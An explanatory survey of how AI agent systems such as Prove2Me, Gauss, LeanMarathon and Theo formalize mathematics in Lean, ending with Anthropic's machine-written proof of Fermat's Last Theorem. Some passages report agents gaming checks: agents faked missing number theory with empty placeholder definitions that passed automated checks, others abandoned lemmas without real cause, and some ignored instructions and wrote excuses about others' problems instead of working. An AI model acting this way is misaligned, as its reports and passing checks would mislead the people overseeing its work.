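The matrix spectrum lemma gives the eigenvalues of Aₙ. Multiplying Aₙ by itself produces n in every diagonal position and 0 elsewhere, because the signs make the other terms cancel. Every eigenvalue therefore has square n, so it is either √n or −√n. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, here 0, so half of them are √n and half are −√n. For n = 3, the matrix has eight rows, so √3 and −√3 each occur four times.

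Cauchy's interlace theorem states that deleting k rows and the matching columns from a symmetric matrix leaves a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is at least the (k + 1)th largest eigenvalue of the original. Choosing five of the cube's eight vertices means deleting the rows and columns of the other three, so the largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix is at least the fourth largest of the original, which is √3. This step needs more than half of the vertices. Choosing only four would mean four deletions, and the lower bound would be the fifth largest eigenvalue, −√3, which is too small to be useful.

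By the degree bound, if the largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix is λ, some chosen vertex has at least λ chosen neighbours. The proof uses a vector that the matrix multiplies by λ, and the vertex where that vector's entry is largest in size, say v. Multiplying by the matrix gives a number of size λv at this vertex. That number is the result of adding and subtracting the entries of the vertex's chosen neighbours. None of those entries is larger in size than v, so there must be at least λ of them. When λ is at least √3, the vertex therefore has at least two chosen neighbours.

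The proof-sketch imports the formal statements of these three lemmas and of a small lemma about the entries of Aₙ, and derives Huang's theorem from them without any `sorry`. To fit with the other parts, the formal degree bound uses a plain adjacency relation instead of Mathlib's definition of a graph, because that form applies directly to subsets of the cube.

### When a proposed lemma is false

Suppose the sketch had relied on a stronger lemma than Cauchy's, the false claim that deleting vertices never lowers the largest eigenvalue. Anyone who assumed this could delete every vertex but one and conclude that the one remaining vertex has at least √n remaining neighbours. Lean would accept the conditional proof, because this absurd conclusion does follow from the false lemma. But nobody could prove the lemma, so the theorem would never count as proved.

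In the Prove2Me mission on Huang's theorem, one AI agent proposed a proof sketch that imported a false lemma, `gotsman_linial`, which was meant to formalize the translation between cubes and Boolean functions. A second agent disproved the lemma. The first agent then proposed `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, which added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma closed the whole branch.

The new name suggests that the problem was in the zero case. On paper, the translation is that a lower bound h(n) for the cube problem holds in every dimension n exactly when every Boolean function of degree d has sensitivity at least h(d). The degree here is that of the polynomial that represents the function. A constant function has degree 0 and sensitivity 0, so the bound on sensitivity fails if h(0) is positive. But a cube condition that starts at n = 1 doesn't constrain h(0), a gap that a human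 reader would fill without noticing.

To disprove a statement on Prove2Me, a worker submits a proof of its negation, which the platform checks like any other proof. So an agent can show that another agent's lemma is false without anyone having to trust either of them. A failed proof attempt is much weaker evidence, since the lemma may be true but hard to prove. When the AI prover in *Goedel-Architect* (2026) gives up on a lemma, it has to judge whether the statement is wrong or the proof is too hard. In the first case it explains how to repair the statement, and in the second it suggests smaller lemmas. CoCo-Prover tests its helper lemmas on random cases before using them. When it later finds a counterexample to one, it discards only the work that depended on that lemma.

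A division can be correct but unhelpful. For example, an agent could "reduce" a theorem to a single child that restates it in other words, and the conditional proof would pass even though the project had made no progress. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open submission will attract worthless and malicious material, and suggest that a reputation system might help.

### Letting many workers act at once

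The PFR volunteers worked in shared files, replacing one `sorry` after another. Chen and colleagues argue that this stops working well with large numbers of agents. When somebody changes a file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if the change affects only a proof. Agents that edit the same files also interfere with each other. Large projects have dealt with this by having maintainers or a supervising agent merge the changes, but then everyone waits in one queue.

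Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files. Each theorem has a card with its formal statement, the imports it needs and a plain-language description. A conditional proof imports only the statements of its children, so an agent can work on Cauchy's theorem without downloading or compiling Huang's. Once the platform has accepted proofs of all the children, it automatically marks the parent as proved.

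Nobody can edit a statement or a proof-sketch after submitting it. This rule prevents accidents like the stray `sorry` in the PFR project, but it also rules out small repairs. The agent that corrected `gotsman_linial` had to post a new lemma, and a proof-sketch that imports a faulty statement can't switch to the corrected version, so someone has to write another sketch.

Agents working apart can also formalize the same lemma in incompatible ways, so that neither can use the other's version. Prove2Me tries to prevent this with milestones. A milestone is an important step, usually copied word for word from the source paper or textbook, with a link to the one formal statement everybody should use. The mission's leader, called the captain, chooses the milestones. The mission on Huang's theorem had four, including Cauchy's theorem and the matrix spectrum.

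Proved theorems go into a searchable store called Formalpedia, which any later proof may import from. The platform tells agents to search it before they state anything new, and gives contributors credit when others import their statements. Even so, by Claude's own account, about two in five theorem statements in the Fermat project's proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another file.

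Unlike Prove2Me, Choir uses a central queue. A supervising agent writes the statements and publishes them as tasks, and a worker claims one by commenting on it. A claim expires after a day without activity. If the task is too hard, the worker can return a conditional proof with a list of new lemmas, which become new tasks. An automatic gate rebuilds every submission and checks for new axioms, leftover placeholders and altered statements. The supervising agent then reviews whatever passes. Qi and Weber have tried this only on textbook-sized projects with a few workers, and they expect that a single supervisor might lose track of a much larger project.

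### What the missions achieved

Contributors completed several missions on Prove2Me between mid-June and the end of July 2026. Chen and colleagues compared four of them with an earlier project in which a team at Meta used a centrally run swarm of agents to formalize an algebraic combinatorics textbook.

| Project | Lines of Lean | Cost | Agents | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matrix completion (paper) | 81,000 | $600 | 9 | 16 |
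| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem (paper) | 55,000 | $400 | 3 | 8 |
| *Bandit Algorithms* (textbook) | 151,000 | $400 | 6 | 13 |
| *Introduction to Linear Optimization* (textbook) | 17,000 | $200 | 4 | 7 |
| Algebraic combinatorics (textbook, central swarm) | 130,000 | $100,000 | 30,000 | 7 |

The table shows that a few people with ordinary subscriptions can now complete a formal development the size of a textbook in about two weeks. It doesn't establish that the platform made formalization hundreds of times cheaper. Chen and colleagues warn that these are case studies and "not a controlled experiment". The books and papers differ in difficulty, and the missions used newer AI models than the swarm did. The costs also aren't comparable, because the swarm's is an estimate of metered charges for every call to the model, while the others count flat monthly subscriptions at about $200 per person,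 however much computation the agents used. Lines of code are also a poor measure of how much mathematics a project contains.

A fair test of the platform would keep the model fixed and change only how the agents cooperate, which Chen and colleagues leave to future work. The Fermat project provides weak evidence that the platform helps. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively, and that the effort succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me. This wasn't a controlled comparison either, and the failed attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate.

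By August 2026 the platform had 186 open missions, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), the project's page at Columbia. One is the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, an open problem about elliptic curves. Agents can prove any number of conditional results about the conjecture, but it will stay open until they have proved every lemma that at least one proof of it depends on.

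## How AI provers moved from single lemmas to whole projects

On Prove2Me, AI agents divide theorems into lemmas, write formal statements of the lemmas and prove them. In the PFR project of 2023, people did all three jobs. Over the next two and a half years, AI systems took over much of the proving, then the writing of many formal statements, and in some projects the division into lemmas too.

### Autocomplete for Lean

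The PFR project made little use of AI, but GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of a program, did help. In a post on 19 November 2023, Tao described a trick he was learning. After formalizing a quantity I₁, he wrote a comment in English describing a similar quantity, I₂, and Copilot often correctly adapted the line of code for I₁. It could adapt an estimate in the same way. This saved him some trouble with Lean's syntax, but he still supplied the mathematics himself.

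When the project ended, another forum member suggested that the language model GPT-4 could write blueprints. Tao thought it much more feasible for language models to translate English into a blueprint, or a blueprint into Lean, than to go from English to Lean in one step. Several later systems put a plan between the paper and the code.

In mid-2024, formalization was still slow. In *Machine assisted proof*, Tao (2024) estimated that a correct formal proof was about twenty times as hard to write as an ordinary one. He saw no fundamental obstacle to making formal proofs easier to write than ordinary ones, with help from AI and other tools.

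### Twenty-two million small questions

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a project whose goal was already a list of separate questions, so nobody had to work out how to divide it. The questions concern operations that take two members of a set and return a member of the same set, as addition does with whole numbers. Examples of laws that such an operation may obey are the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. The project covered the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. The goal was to determine, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, whether every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second.

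For example, the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law. On the set {0, 1}, let x ◇ y be 0 if x and y are both 1, and 1 otherwise. The order of x and y makes no difference, but 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 1 while (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 0.

The project began in September 2024, and by 14 April 2025 contributors had settled every question in Lean. About 37% of the implications are true. Only 10,657 of these needed a direct proof. The rest follow from them, because a law that implies a second law also implies everything the second one implies. Automated theorem provers such as Vampire and Prover9 could find a complete set of direct proofs. These are older search programs that apply fixed rules of logic very quickly and contain no language model. People wrote very few of the direct proofs by hand.

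To show that an implication is false, someone has to find an operation that obeys the first law and breaks the second. In many cases, a small table like the one above or a simple formula was enough, and programs could search for these. Perhaps two dozen cases each needed a delicate construction designed specifically for it. The hardest took several months, and its Lean proof, written by several contributors, is just over 4,000 lines long.

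Language models did little in this project. They helped with code for the website and completed some lines of Lean. ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that, after contributors verified it, settled every implication from one law. On most of the hard cases, the models suggested nothing useful that people hadn't already thought of.

The project also shows why an untrusted program should supply a certificate. Automated provers are complicated and can have bugs, so contributors used their output to reconstruct proofs that Lean could check. Some contributors also entered a question into a prover incorrectly, with "for all" applying to the wrong part of a formula, and obtained false proofs of an implication about finite sets that is still open. Bolan and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict which implications are true. It was right 99.7% of the time, but that leaves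 about 66,000 wrong answers, and the predictions don't show which ones are wrong.

### Gauss finishes other people's projects

In July 2025 Kontorovich and Tao announced that, after 18 months of work, progress had slowed on formalizing the strong prime number theorem, a version with a better error estimate. In September a company called Math Inc. announced that its AI system, Gauss, had built on the existing project and finished the formalization in three weeks. Gauss combines language models with Lean, and it translated the remaining definitions and arguments into Lean as well as proving the results.

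The same was true of its best-known result, on sphere packing. The problem is to find the largest fraction of space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the best arrangement in eight dimensions centres the balls on a pattern of points called the E₈ lattice, which fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%.

Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, began formalizing the proof in March 2024. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) explains that people wrote the blueprint, the definitions of a packing and its density, the formal statement of the main theorem and about 20,000 lines of Lean in total.

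The proof relies on a "magic" function. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown that any function with certain properties gives an upper limit on the density of every packing, and Viazovska found one whose limit is exactly the density of the E₈ packing. Her function combines two pieces, one that the Fourier transform leaves unchanged and one whose sign it reverses. The team had not yet proved these two facts in Lean. The argument for them changes the path of an integral, and the new path touches a line where the functions inside the integral are undefined.

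Gauss proved both facts and everything else that was missing. It finished the theorem in five days in February 2026. The project grew to 80,000 lines, which a later pass cut to 60,000. Hariharan and colleagues, one of whom works at Math Inc., report that producing the proof was easier than cleaning it up. Gauss repeated the same patterns instead of turning them into shared lemmas, proved special cases of theorems already in Mathlib, and wrote a proof that 4 = 2 + 2. Other proofs ran to hundreds of lines. When the team described the result, they were still working out how closely the code followed the blueprint's proof.

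Gauss then formalized the corresponding theorem in 24 dimensions. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* that it worked this time from the original paper, not from a blueprint prepared by people, and that the two proofs total about 200,000 lines. So Gauss had to divide this proof itself, though it didn't start from nothing, because the result in 24 dimensions builds on the one in eight. Math Inc. has not disclosed how much computing power Gauss used, so its computing use is hard to compare with that of other projects.

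The original team had welcomed AI-written contributions, which it revised to its own standards, and Math Inc. had worked openly with the team in November 2025. Then the company stopped communicating and finished the proof in secret. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Jeremy Avigad (2026), who directs an institute that promotes computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, recalls Hariharan arriving at his office door "looking pale" after learning about it. Avigad also quotes another mathematician who called what happened a "drive-by proving".

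Members of the Lean community helped the team respond. They worried that early-career researchers would lose credit for almost two years of work, and even more that Math Inc. would declare the project finished, leaving nobody with a reason to improve the code. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, and the team had wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work. Math Inc. then agreed to credit the team and help revise the code in the open. According to Avigad, the community became cautiously optimistic.

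### A textbook in a week

In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave agents all three jobs. This is the centrally run Meta project whose cost Chen and colleagues compared with those of the Prove2Me missions. The researchers chose a graduate text on algebraic combinatorics, more than 500 pages long, partly because Mathlib contains little of its material. They also gave the agents no internet access, so the agents had little to copy.

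In their first design, one agent wrote all the definitions and theorem statements for a paper and then launched another agent to prove each theorem. This worked for simple papers or single chapters, but the supervising agent couldn't keep track of anything larger. The researchers then organised the agents like a team of programmers. "Sketchers" wrote the formal statements for a chapter, with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and "provers" replaced each `sorry`. Two reviewers examined every proposed change, one comparing the statements with the book and the other judging the code. "Maintainers" worked through a shared list of open problems.

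In a week, about 30,000 runs of Claude 4.5 Opus produced 130,000 lines of Lean, covering all 340 of the project's target theorems and definitions. Only about 12% of the runs ended with a change that entered the project. Roughly half of the text the agents read was in runs that the researchers lost in restarts, mostly because of early technical problems. The estimated cost of $100,000 therefore includes a lot of waste, and Gloeckle and colleagues think a better-run version could cost three to ten times less with the same model.

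People watched the run but didn't plan the proofs. They stopped the run a few times, changed the agents' instructions and asked other agents for detailed reports on what was blocking progress. They also checked a sample of the important statements and acknowledge that some of the others may not match the book's meaning.

*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), which describes a project on a logic textbook, suggests how much a fuller check might involve. Agents planned and wrote the Lean code, and specialists spent about six person-months reviewing it. The specialists raised more than 600 issues and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. In one early mistake, the agents misstated the rule for proving that something holds for every object. They left out the condition that the proof must use an arbitrary object, about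 which it assumes nothing special. Without that condition, one could assume that a particular number is even and conclude that every number is even. Lean accepted the definition because it is possible to define a faulty system of logic and prove theorems about it.

### Two designs for research papers

A textbook explains most of its steps, so agents can largely follow its plan. A research paper often leaves out steps that experts can fill in, and sometimes contains errors. Two systems from 2026 handle these gaps and errors differently. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds everything around a blueprint that agents keep revising. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) presents Theo, in which one supervising agent directs many others and can return to an earlier stage when something goes wrong.

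| | LeanMarathon | Theo |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Draft a blueprint of the whole paper | Define concepts that Mathlib lacks |
| Check on the main statement | A separate agent compares it with the intended theorem | Two AI models compare it with the paper, partly by translating it back into English |
| Order of work | Prove the lemmas, then the theorem | Prove the theorem from unproved lemmas, then the lemmas |
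| Results from earlier papers | Agents must prove them | Agents may assume them as axioms |
| Research papers formalized | 2 | 7 |

In LeanMarathon, a "Blueprinter" reads the paper and writes every formal statement, with `sorry` as each proof. A "Target-Reviewer" checks the main statements before any proving starts, because a mistake there would waste all the later work. "Workers" then take lemmas whose dependencies already have proofs. Before trying to prove a lemma, a worker checks that the formal statement matches the lemma's description and gives later lemmas what they need. It also looks for a counterexample if possible. The worker may not change the statement, so if the statement looks wrong, it reports the problem to a "Refiner", which can change the blueprint.

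Theo checks definitions more carefully. Before using a new definition, it writes well-known facts about the concept as test lemmas and tries to prove them, much as a programmer tests a function on simple cases. If a definition of a graph made it impossible to prove that every edge has two ends, for instance, the definition would probably be wrong. Several agents attempt each definition in parallel, and Theo chooses among the results by how many test lemmas each agent proved, whether the definition has the right meaning and how short the code is.

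Theo proves a theorem from its lemmas before proving the lemmas themselves, which shows early whether they are strong enough. LeanMarathon may prove a lemma that later turns out not to help, although its workers' first check should catch some of these cases. Theo can also formalize papers in areas that Mathlib hardly covers, because it can state cited theorems as axioms. The result then depends on those theorems, and somebody has to check that each axiom states its theorem correctly. Two of Theo's seven formalizations needed no such axioms.

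LeanMarathon proved seven main theorems from two papers on problems posed by Erdős, along with the lemmas they needed, for a total of 258 results. At OpenAI's listed prices, the three runs cost about $1,070. LeanMarathon divided the proofs into much smaller steps than the papers did. One proof takes about 62 lines of text and has no separate lemmas, but the agents needed about 84 blueprint entries for it. One step, described in the paper as "a routine calculation", became about 14 lemmas.

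Zhang and colleagues gave the same material to Aristotle, a commercial system from Harmonic, and it proved none of the main theorems they tried. The two systems use different AI models, so this result doesn't show that LeanMarathon's design caused the difference. A comparison with an earlier version of LeanMarathon is more informative.

### What goes wrong in long runs

Agents lose track of the goal because a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and failed attempts and error messages soon fill that space. Theo sends each subtask to a separate agent, so the supervisor has room to reason about the whole proof. LeanMarathon's agents share memory only through the blueprint and the project's public record of changes and problems.

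The earlier version of LeanMarathon stored its plan in a blueprint, but after about twelve days the project had nearly 13,000 lines, 26 remaining uses of `sorry` and none of its four main theorems. The run's records show two problems. The agent that repaired the blueprint couldn't see the original paper, and when a lemma failed, it invented new lemmas unrelated to the paper's argument, which other agents then tried to prove. Workers could also give up on any lemma whose proof they expected to exceed a fixed number of lines, and they often did. The new version let the repair agent read the paper and let workers give up only because of a real defect. It finished in about three days. Zhang and colleagues changed both rules together, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

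Gloeckle and colleagues saw a different problem, in which agents ignored their instructions and tried to prove theorems that the textbook only mentioned. For one such theorem, which counts the ways to cover a board with dominoes, agents began to develop a whole theory that the book didn't need. When the researchers required more careful reports, some agents became "LLM bureaucrats", the researchers' term for agents that wrote at length about why somebody else's problem kept them from working.

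**Agents duplicate one another's work.** In the textbook project, agents working on three chapters each defined the same kind of sequence. Another agent noticed and wrote a shared definition, so for a while there were four. The agents switched two chapters to the shared version. The third already had 8,000 lines that relied on its own definition, so they left it alone and proved the two definitions equivalent. Duplication makes the code longer and later changes harder, though it doesn't make a proof wrong.

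**Some intermediate statements are false.** LeanMarathon's workers caught several false lemmas by trying special cases. One lemma's conclusion reduced to 1 ≤ 0, and another's to 4/3 ≤ 2/3. The workers also found a gap in one of the published proofs.

A wrong definition can do more damage than a false lemma. The textbook takes five pages to define the Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for changing some of the entries in a table of numbers. Agents defined it twice and got it wrong in a different way each time. Provers proved many lemmas that happened to be true for the wrong versions. For other lemmas, they found counterexamples and wrote comments, but none traced the problem to the definition. The reviewers may have made this worse by insisting that no change should break existing code. Theo's test lemmas address this problem, although a wrong definition could still pass if the tests are too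 easy.

**Merging becomes slow.** The textbook agents all submitted changes to a single queue. By the time a change reached the front, another change had often made it out of date, and the agent had to repair it and wait again. Some agents gave up and reported the delay as a new problem, which launched more agents and made the queue longer. LeanMarathon avoids this by letting each worker edit only its own lemma and a small area just before it. Its workers added 135 changes, up to 16 in a single round, without a conflict. The project was much smaller than the textbook, but the rule doesn't obviously depend on size.

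### Where provers stood in mid-2026

Short competition problems no longer distinguish the best systems. Ju and colleagues report that two AI provers solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a hard contest for undergraduates, and a third solved 11. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested Theo on 32 problems chosen at random from a collection of past Putnam problems, and it proved them all for about $5 each.

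Some systems also no longer needed people to supply the proof. Ju and colleagues used one agent to find an informal proof for an open algebra problem from 2014 and another, Archon, to formalize it and fill gaps in the argument, with almost no human involvement.

Missing background was a bigger obstacle than hard lemmas. Zhang and colleagues tried LeanMarathon on OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof relies on much number theory that Mathlib doesn't contain, and LeanMarathon forbids axioms. The agents faked the missing theory by defining an empty stand-in for the number systems the proof needed and filling in a key step with placeholder values. Lean and the project's automatic checks accepted the code, but it proved nothing of interest. The fake was discovered only because the run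 got stuck on later steps that needed actual properties of those number systems.

Agents can sometimes complete a proof even when Mathlib lacks the background it needs. Anthropic's agents completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on Prove2Me in August 2026. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, so it had to include whatever background Mathlib lacked.

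## Fermat's Last Theorem: the human-led project and the machine-written proof

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, after spending a year, partly with Richard Taylor, repairing a gap that a reviewer had exposed. The Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed formalizing it about a decade later, according to Anthropic's announcement of its own proof. Kevin Buzzard began such a project at Imperial College London in 2024 and expected it to take years. In August 2026 Anthropic's agents completed a formal proof by a different route in eleven days.

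### The proof in outline

Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some positive whole numbers a, b and c and a prime p of at least 5. Gerhard Frey used such a solution to define the cubic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), an example of an elliptic curve. Wiles and Taylor proved that curves of this kind are modular, which means that a very symmetric function, called a modular form, encodes how many solutions the curve's equation has when one keeps only remainders after division by a prime. Every modular form has a level, a whole number that roughly measures how complicated it is. Ken Ribet proved that part of the Frey curve's structure would also have to come from a modular form of level 2. (This step, known as level lowering, requires a condition that holds by a theorem of Barry Mazur.) But no suitable form of level 2 exists, so there is no Frey curve and therefore no solution.

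Modularity is easier to understand from an example. Take the simpler curve y² + y = x³ − x². If one keeps only remainders after division by 2, the equation has 4 solutions. It also has 4 with remainders after division by 3, and 4 again for 5. Subtracting the number of solutions from the prime gives −2, −1 and 1. Now multiply out this product:

```text
q × (1 − q)² (1 − q²)² (1 − q³)² … × (1 − q¹¹)² (1 − q²²)² (1 − q³³)² …
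  = q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + …
```

The coefficients of q², q³ and q⁵ are the same three numbers, −2, −1 and 1, and the match continues for every prime. The product is a modular form of level 11. Wiles had to show that a form like this exists for every curve in a large family that would include Frey's.

### The Imperial College project

The EPSRC, a British public research funder, is giving Buzzard £1 million over five years, until September 2029. The project's page in Lean's package index, Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*, credits the route almost entirely to Taylor, who planned it in discussions with Buzzard. Buzzard told him what would be easy or hard to do in Lean, and Taylor took this into account when constructing the proof. The proof uses refinements of the original method by Mark Kisin, Chandrashekhar Khare, Jean-Pierre Wintenberger and others, so Imperial College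 London's *A Blueprint for Fermat's Last Theorem* describes it as a 21st-century proof. It doesn't use Ribet's theorem.

The blueprint for the first phase is 86 pages long. When Buzzard's group wrote the introduction, Mathlib covered most of an undergraduate degree in mathematics and parts of several master's courses. The group likened its task to teaching a computer a graduate course on the theorem.

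The first phase aims to prove by 2029 that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from results known by the end of the 1980s. *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, a version of the plan, names several of the results that the project will assume without proof, including Mazur's theorem and Robert Langlands's cyclic base change theorem. In his slides *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard compares this phase to formalizing the papers by Wiles and by Taylor and Wiles, about 150 pages together, without formalizing their references.

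He hasn't kept strictly to this aim. He and several collaborators spent most of 2025 defining a space of automorphic forms, which generalize modular forms, and proving that it is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians knew this in the 1960s, so the project could have assumed it. Buzzard did the work because he wanted some of the important objects in the proof to be in Mathlib, where other people could use them.

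The first phase would produce a conditional proof. Lean would certify that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the assumed results, but not that those results are true. People would have to read the formal statements of those results carefully, because anything can be proved from a false assumption. For example, Mazur's theorem implies that an elliptic curve has at most 16 rational points of finite order (points that give zero when added to themselves enough times), and some curves have exactly 16. If somebody typed 15 by mistake, Lean would still accept the conditional proof, but one could also use one of those curves to derive 2 = 3 from the mistaken assumption.

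A project's audit surface is the statements and definitions a person must read to know what the project has proved. A conditional proof of Fermat's Last Theorem proves less than a full one but has a much larger audit surface. To know what the full proof establishes, a person needs to read only a statement about whole numbers, but for the conditional proof they must also understand formal definitions of elliptic curves, automorphic forms and much else.

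### Eleven days in August

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University developed Prove2Me, wanted to see whether Claude could make some progress on the theorem. Claude got further than he expected.

In the failed attempts before the switch to Prove2Me, the agents lost track of the project and, according to DAPLab, duplicated one another's work. Both Anthropic and DAPLab credit the later success to the platform. Peng and his colleagues built it, so these accounts aren't neutral. But the explanation is plausible, because an agent that has lost track can check the shared graph to see which statements are still open.

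The successful run began in the early hours of 7 August. People supplied a one-line formal statement of the theorem and wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. Dozens of agents then worked in parallel, writing formal statements, reviewing one another's statements and proving them. Peng occasionally sent a message about priorities, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", and people sometimes offered encouragement.

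The agents took the main division of the proof from a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor. The argument there rests on a few famous theorems, and the agents proved each of these in the special cases they needed. The following table gives the main steps, from Anthropic's timeline of the run.

| Date | What the agents proved | Its place in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Certain auxiliary primes exist | Wiles and Taylor's modularity argument uses them |
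| 8 August | The 3–5 switch | Lets the modularity argument use the prime 5 when it can't use 3 |
| 11 August | A case of Mazur's theorem | Supplies the condition for level lowering |
| 14 August | The central step of Ribet's argument | Part of level lowering |
| 17 August, 11:05 am | A case of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem | Gives the modularity argument its starting point |
| 17 August, 10:00 pm | The rest of modularity and level lowering | Completes the proof |

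The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of 11 August, their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument. They finished it that evening. On 16 August, one agent handed another a step in the Langlands–Tunnell part and estimated that it would take "weeks". The second agent realised that one of its proofs from two days earlier already contained most of the hard mathematics in a different form. About two and a quarter hours after the handover, it submitted a 7,300-line proof, which the platform accepted on the first try. Four minutes later, another agent's theorem that relied on this step was complete.

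Other estimates were too low. On 10 August an agent checked a lemma that a colleague had expected to take days and found that the proof would need level lowering, which the project estimated would take months. A shortcut worked for the Frey curve itself, but the colleague had stated the lemma for a whole family of curves, and the shortcut didn't work for all of them. An agent that divides a proof can make a lemma much harder by stating it more generally than the next step requires.

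Two of the deepest parts of the proof were still open until the last minutes. The agents had already written conditional proofs above and below the gaps, so when they proved the last open statement, at about 10 pm on 17 August, everything that depended on it was complete within seconds, including level lowering, the modularity argument and Fermat's Last Theorem. The number of finished theorems was therefore a poor measure of how close the project was to completion. It even fell on 13 August, because the agents had rearranged the graph and the final theorem no longer relied on some of the statements they had proved.

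The final proof contains 29,511 theorems that have their own nodes in the graph, and about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the individual proof files. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems on the platform, so fewer than 3% went unused. The proof is about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as long as Mathlib. Anthropic's model, which the company describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, produced about six billion tokens (words or fragments of words). That is around 460 tokens per line of finished code, since the total includes reasoning and failed attempts.

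Formalizing smaller theorems takes far fewer resources. In another experiment, agents on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### What the agents took from earlier projects

Besides Mathlib, the proof draws on two human-led projects, from which it adapts 106 of its about 60,000 files. The opening steps, which turn a supposed solution into a Frey curve, follow the Imperial blueprint. Some of the code for the modularity argument also started from Imperial files.

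The other project, *Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes*, supplies the proof for the exponents 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. To prove the theorem for every n, it is enough to prove it for n = 4, which Fermat did himself, and for odd primes. A solution for n = 15, for instance, would give one for n = 5, because x¹⁵ = (x³)⁵. But Buzzard points out in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that the part of Mazur's work in Anthropic's proof is sufficient only for primes of at least 17, so the smaller odd primes need a different proof.

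All five meet a technical condition called regularity, and Ernst Kummer proved the theorem for regular primes in the 19th century. The smallest prime that isn't regular is 37, so the two arguments together cover every case. Alex Best, Christopher Birkbeck, Riccardo Brasca and others had already formalized the theorem for regular primes. Their code is a tiny part of the total, but without it the proof would have left out several exponents.

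### Agents as reviewers

Before anyone worked on a new statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written. The reviews caught several false statements early. At about 10 am on 15 August, a reviewer found that one statement was false. The agents corrected it, and before 1 pm they had proved everything in that branch of the graph.

Reviewers also made mistakes. On the morning of 17 August, one reported that it had approved a false lemma. It had argued that a particular case was fine, but a second agent computed the case and found a counterexample. No one had yet written a proof that relied on the lemma.

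Another mistake was found that evening, an hour and a half before the end. A reviewer had approved a lemma on the grounds that two maps must be equal if they become equal after multiplication by a number r. This is how ordinary numbers behave, but points on an elliptic curve can behave more like the hours on a clock, where doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2 o'clock. Similarly, the two maps in the lemma could differ by a point that becomes zero when multiplied by r. When another agent objected, the reviewer rechecked its argument, found the error and decided to post a correction. Less than three hours earlier, an agent writing its own statements had started to make the same kind of mistake and had noticed it without help.

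These cases come from excerpts that Claude mostly chose, so they don't show how often the reviewers were wrong. The reviewers also ran the same model as the agents whose work they checked, and might well have shared their blind spots. That would be a serious weakness in most schemes for supervising AI systems, since a mistake that both author and reviewer miss ends up in the result. In this run it could only waste time, because nobody can prove a false lemma.

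An agent's understanding of a proof mattered just as little to the certificate. About five hours after the agents had completed Mazur's part, a human reviewer's remark led one of them to reread the finished statements and work out which of Mazur's arguments the proof followed. Mathematicians usually cite an argument from a 1978 paper for this step, but the agent agreed with the reviewer that the proof used a different one, from 1977.

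### From "Proved" to a single checked proof

At 10:25 pm on 17 August, a team member asked in the group's chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. A Claude agent answered that the accurate description for the moment was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

Caution was warranted because Prove2Me had only compiled the proofs one at a time. The team ran its recheck outside the platform the next morning. A day later, it built the entire proof as one Lean project, which the agent had allowed about a week to do.

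The single build fails if the final theorem relies on any axiom beyond Lean's standard three or if a `sorry` remains anywhere. It also derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the one that people had written for the run. People unconnected with the run wrote Mathlib's version, which involves only whole numbers, so the final theorem would still mean what it should even if an agent had defined modular forms wrongly partway through the proof.

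The team then ran two checking programs by other developers. Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, confirmed that the proof establishes exactly the statement in a separate reference file, and rechecked the whole proof with the kernel. Nanoda, an independent version of the kernel written in another programming language, also accepted the whole proof. The team had modified nanoda slightly to make it faster, but published the changes and did not change its logical rules.

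Up to this point, Anthropic's own team had run every check. Buzzard was the first outsider to test the code, or at least the first to publish an account of it. Anthropic's email reached him at a music festival in Wales, and he at first assumed that the sender, whom he had never heard of, was a crank. He later tried the code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment on his computer, because compiling code from an AI system can in theory do anything, including delete files. His computer soon ran out of memory.

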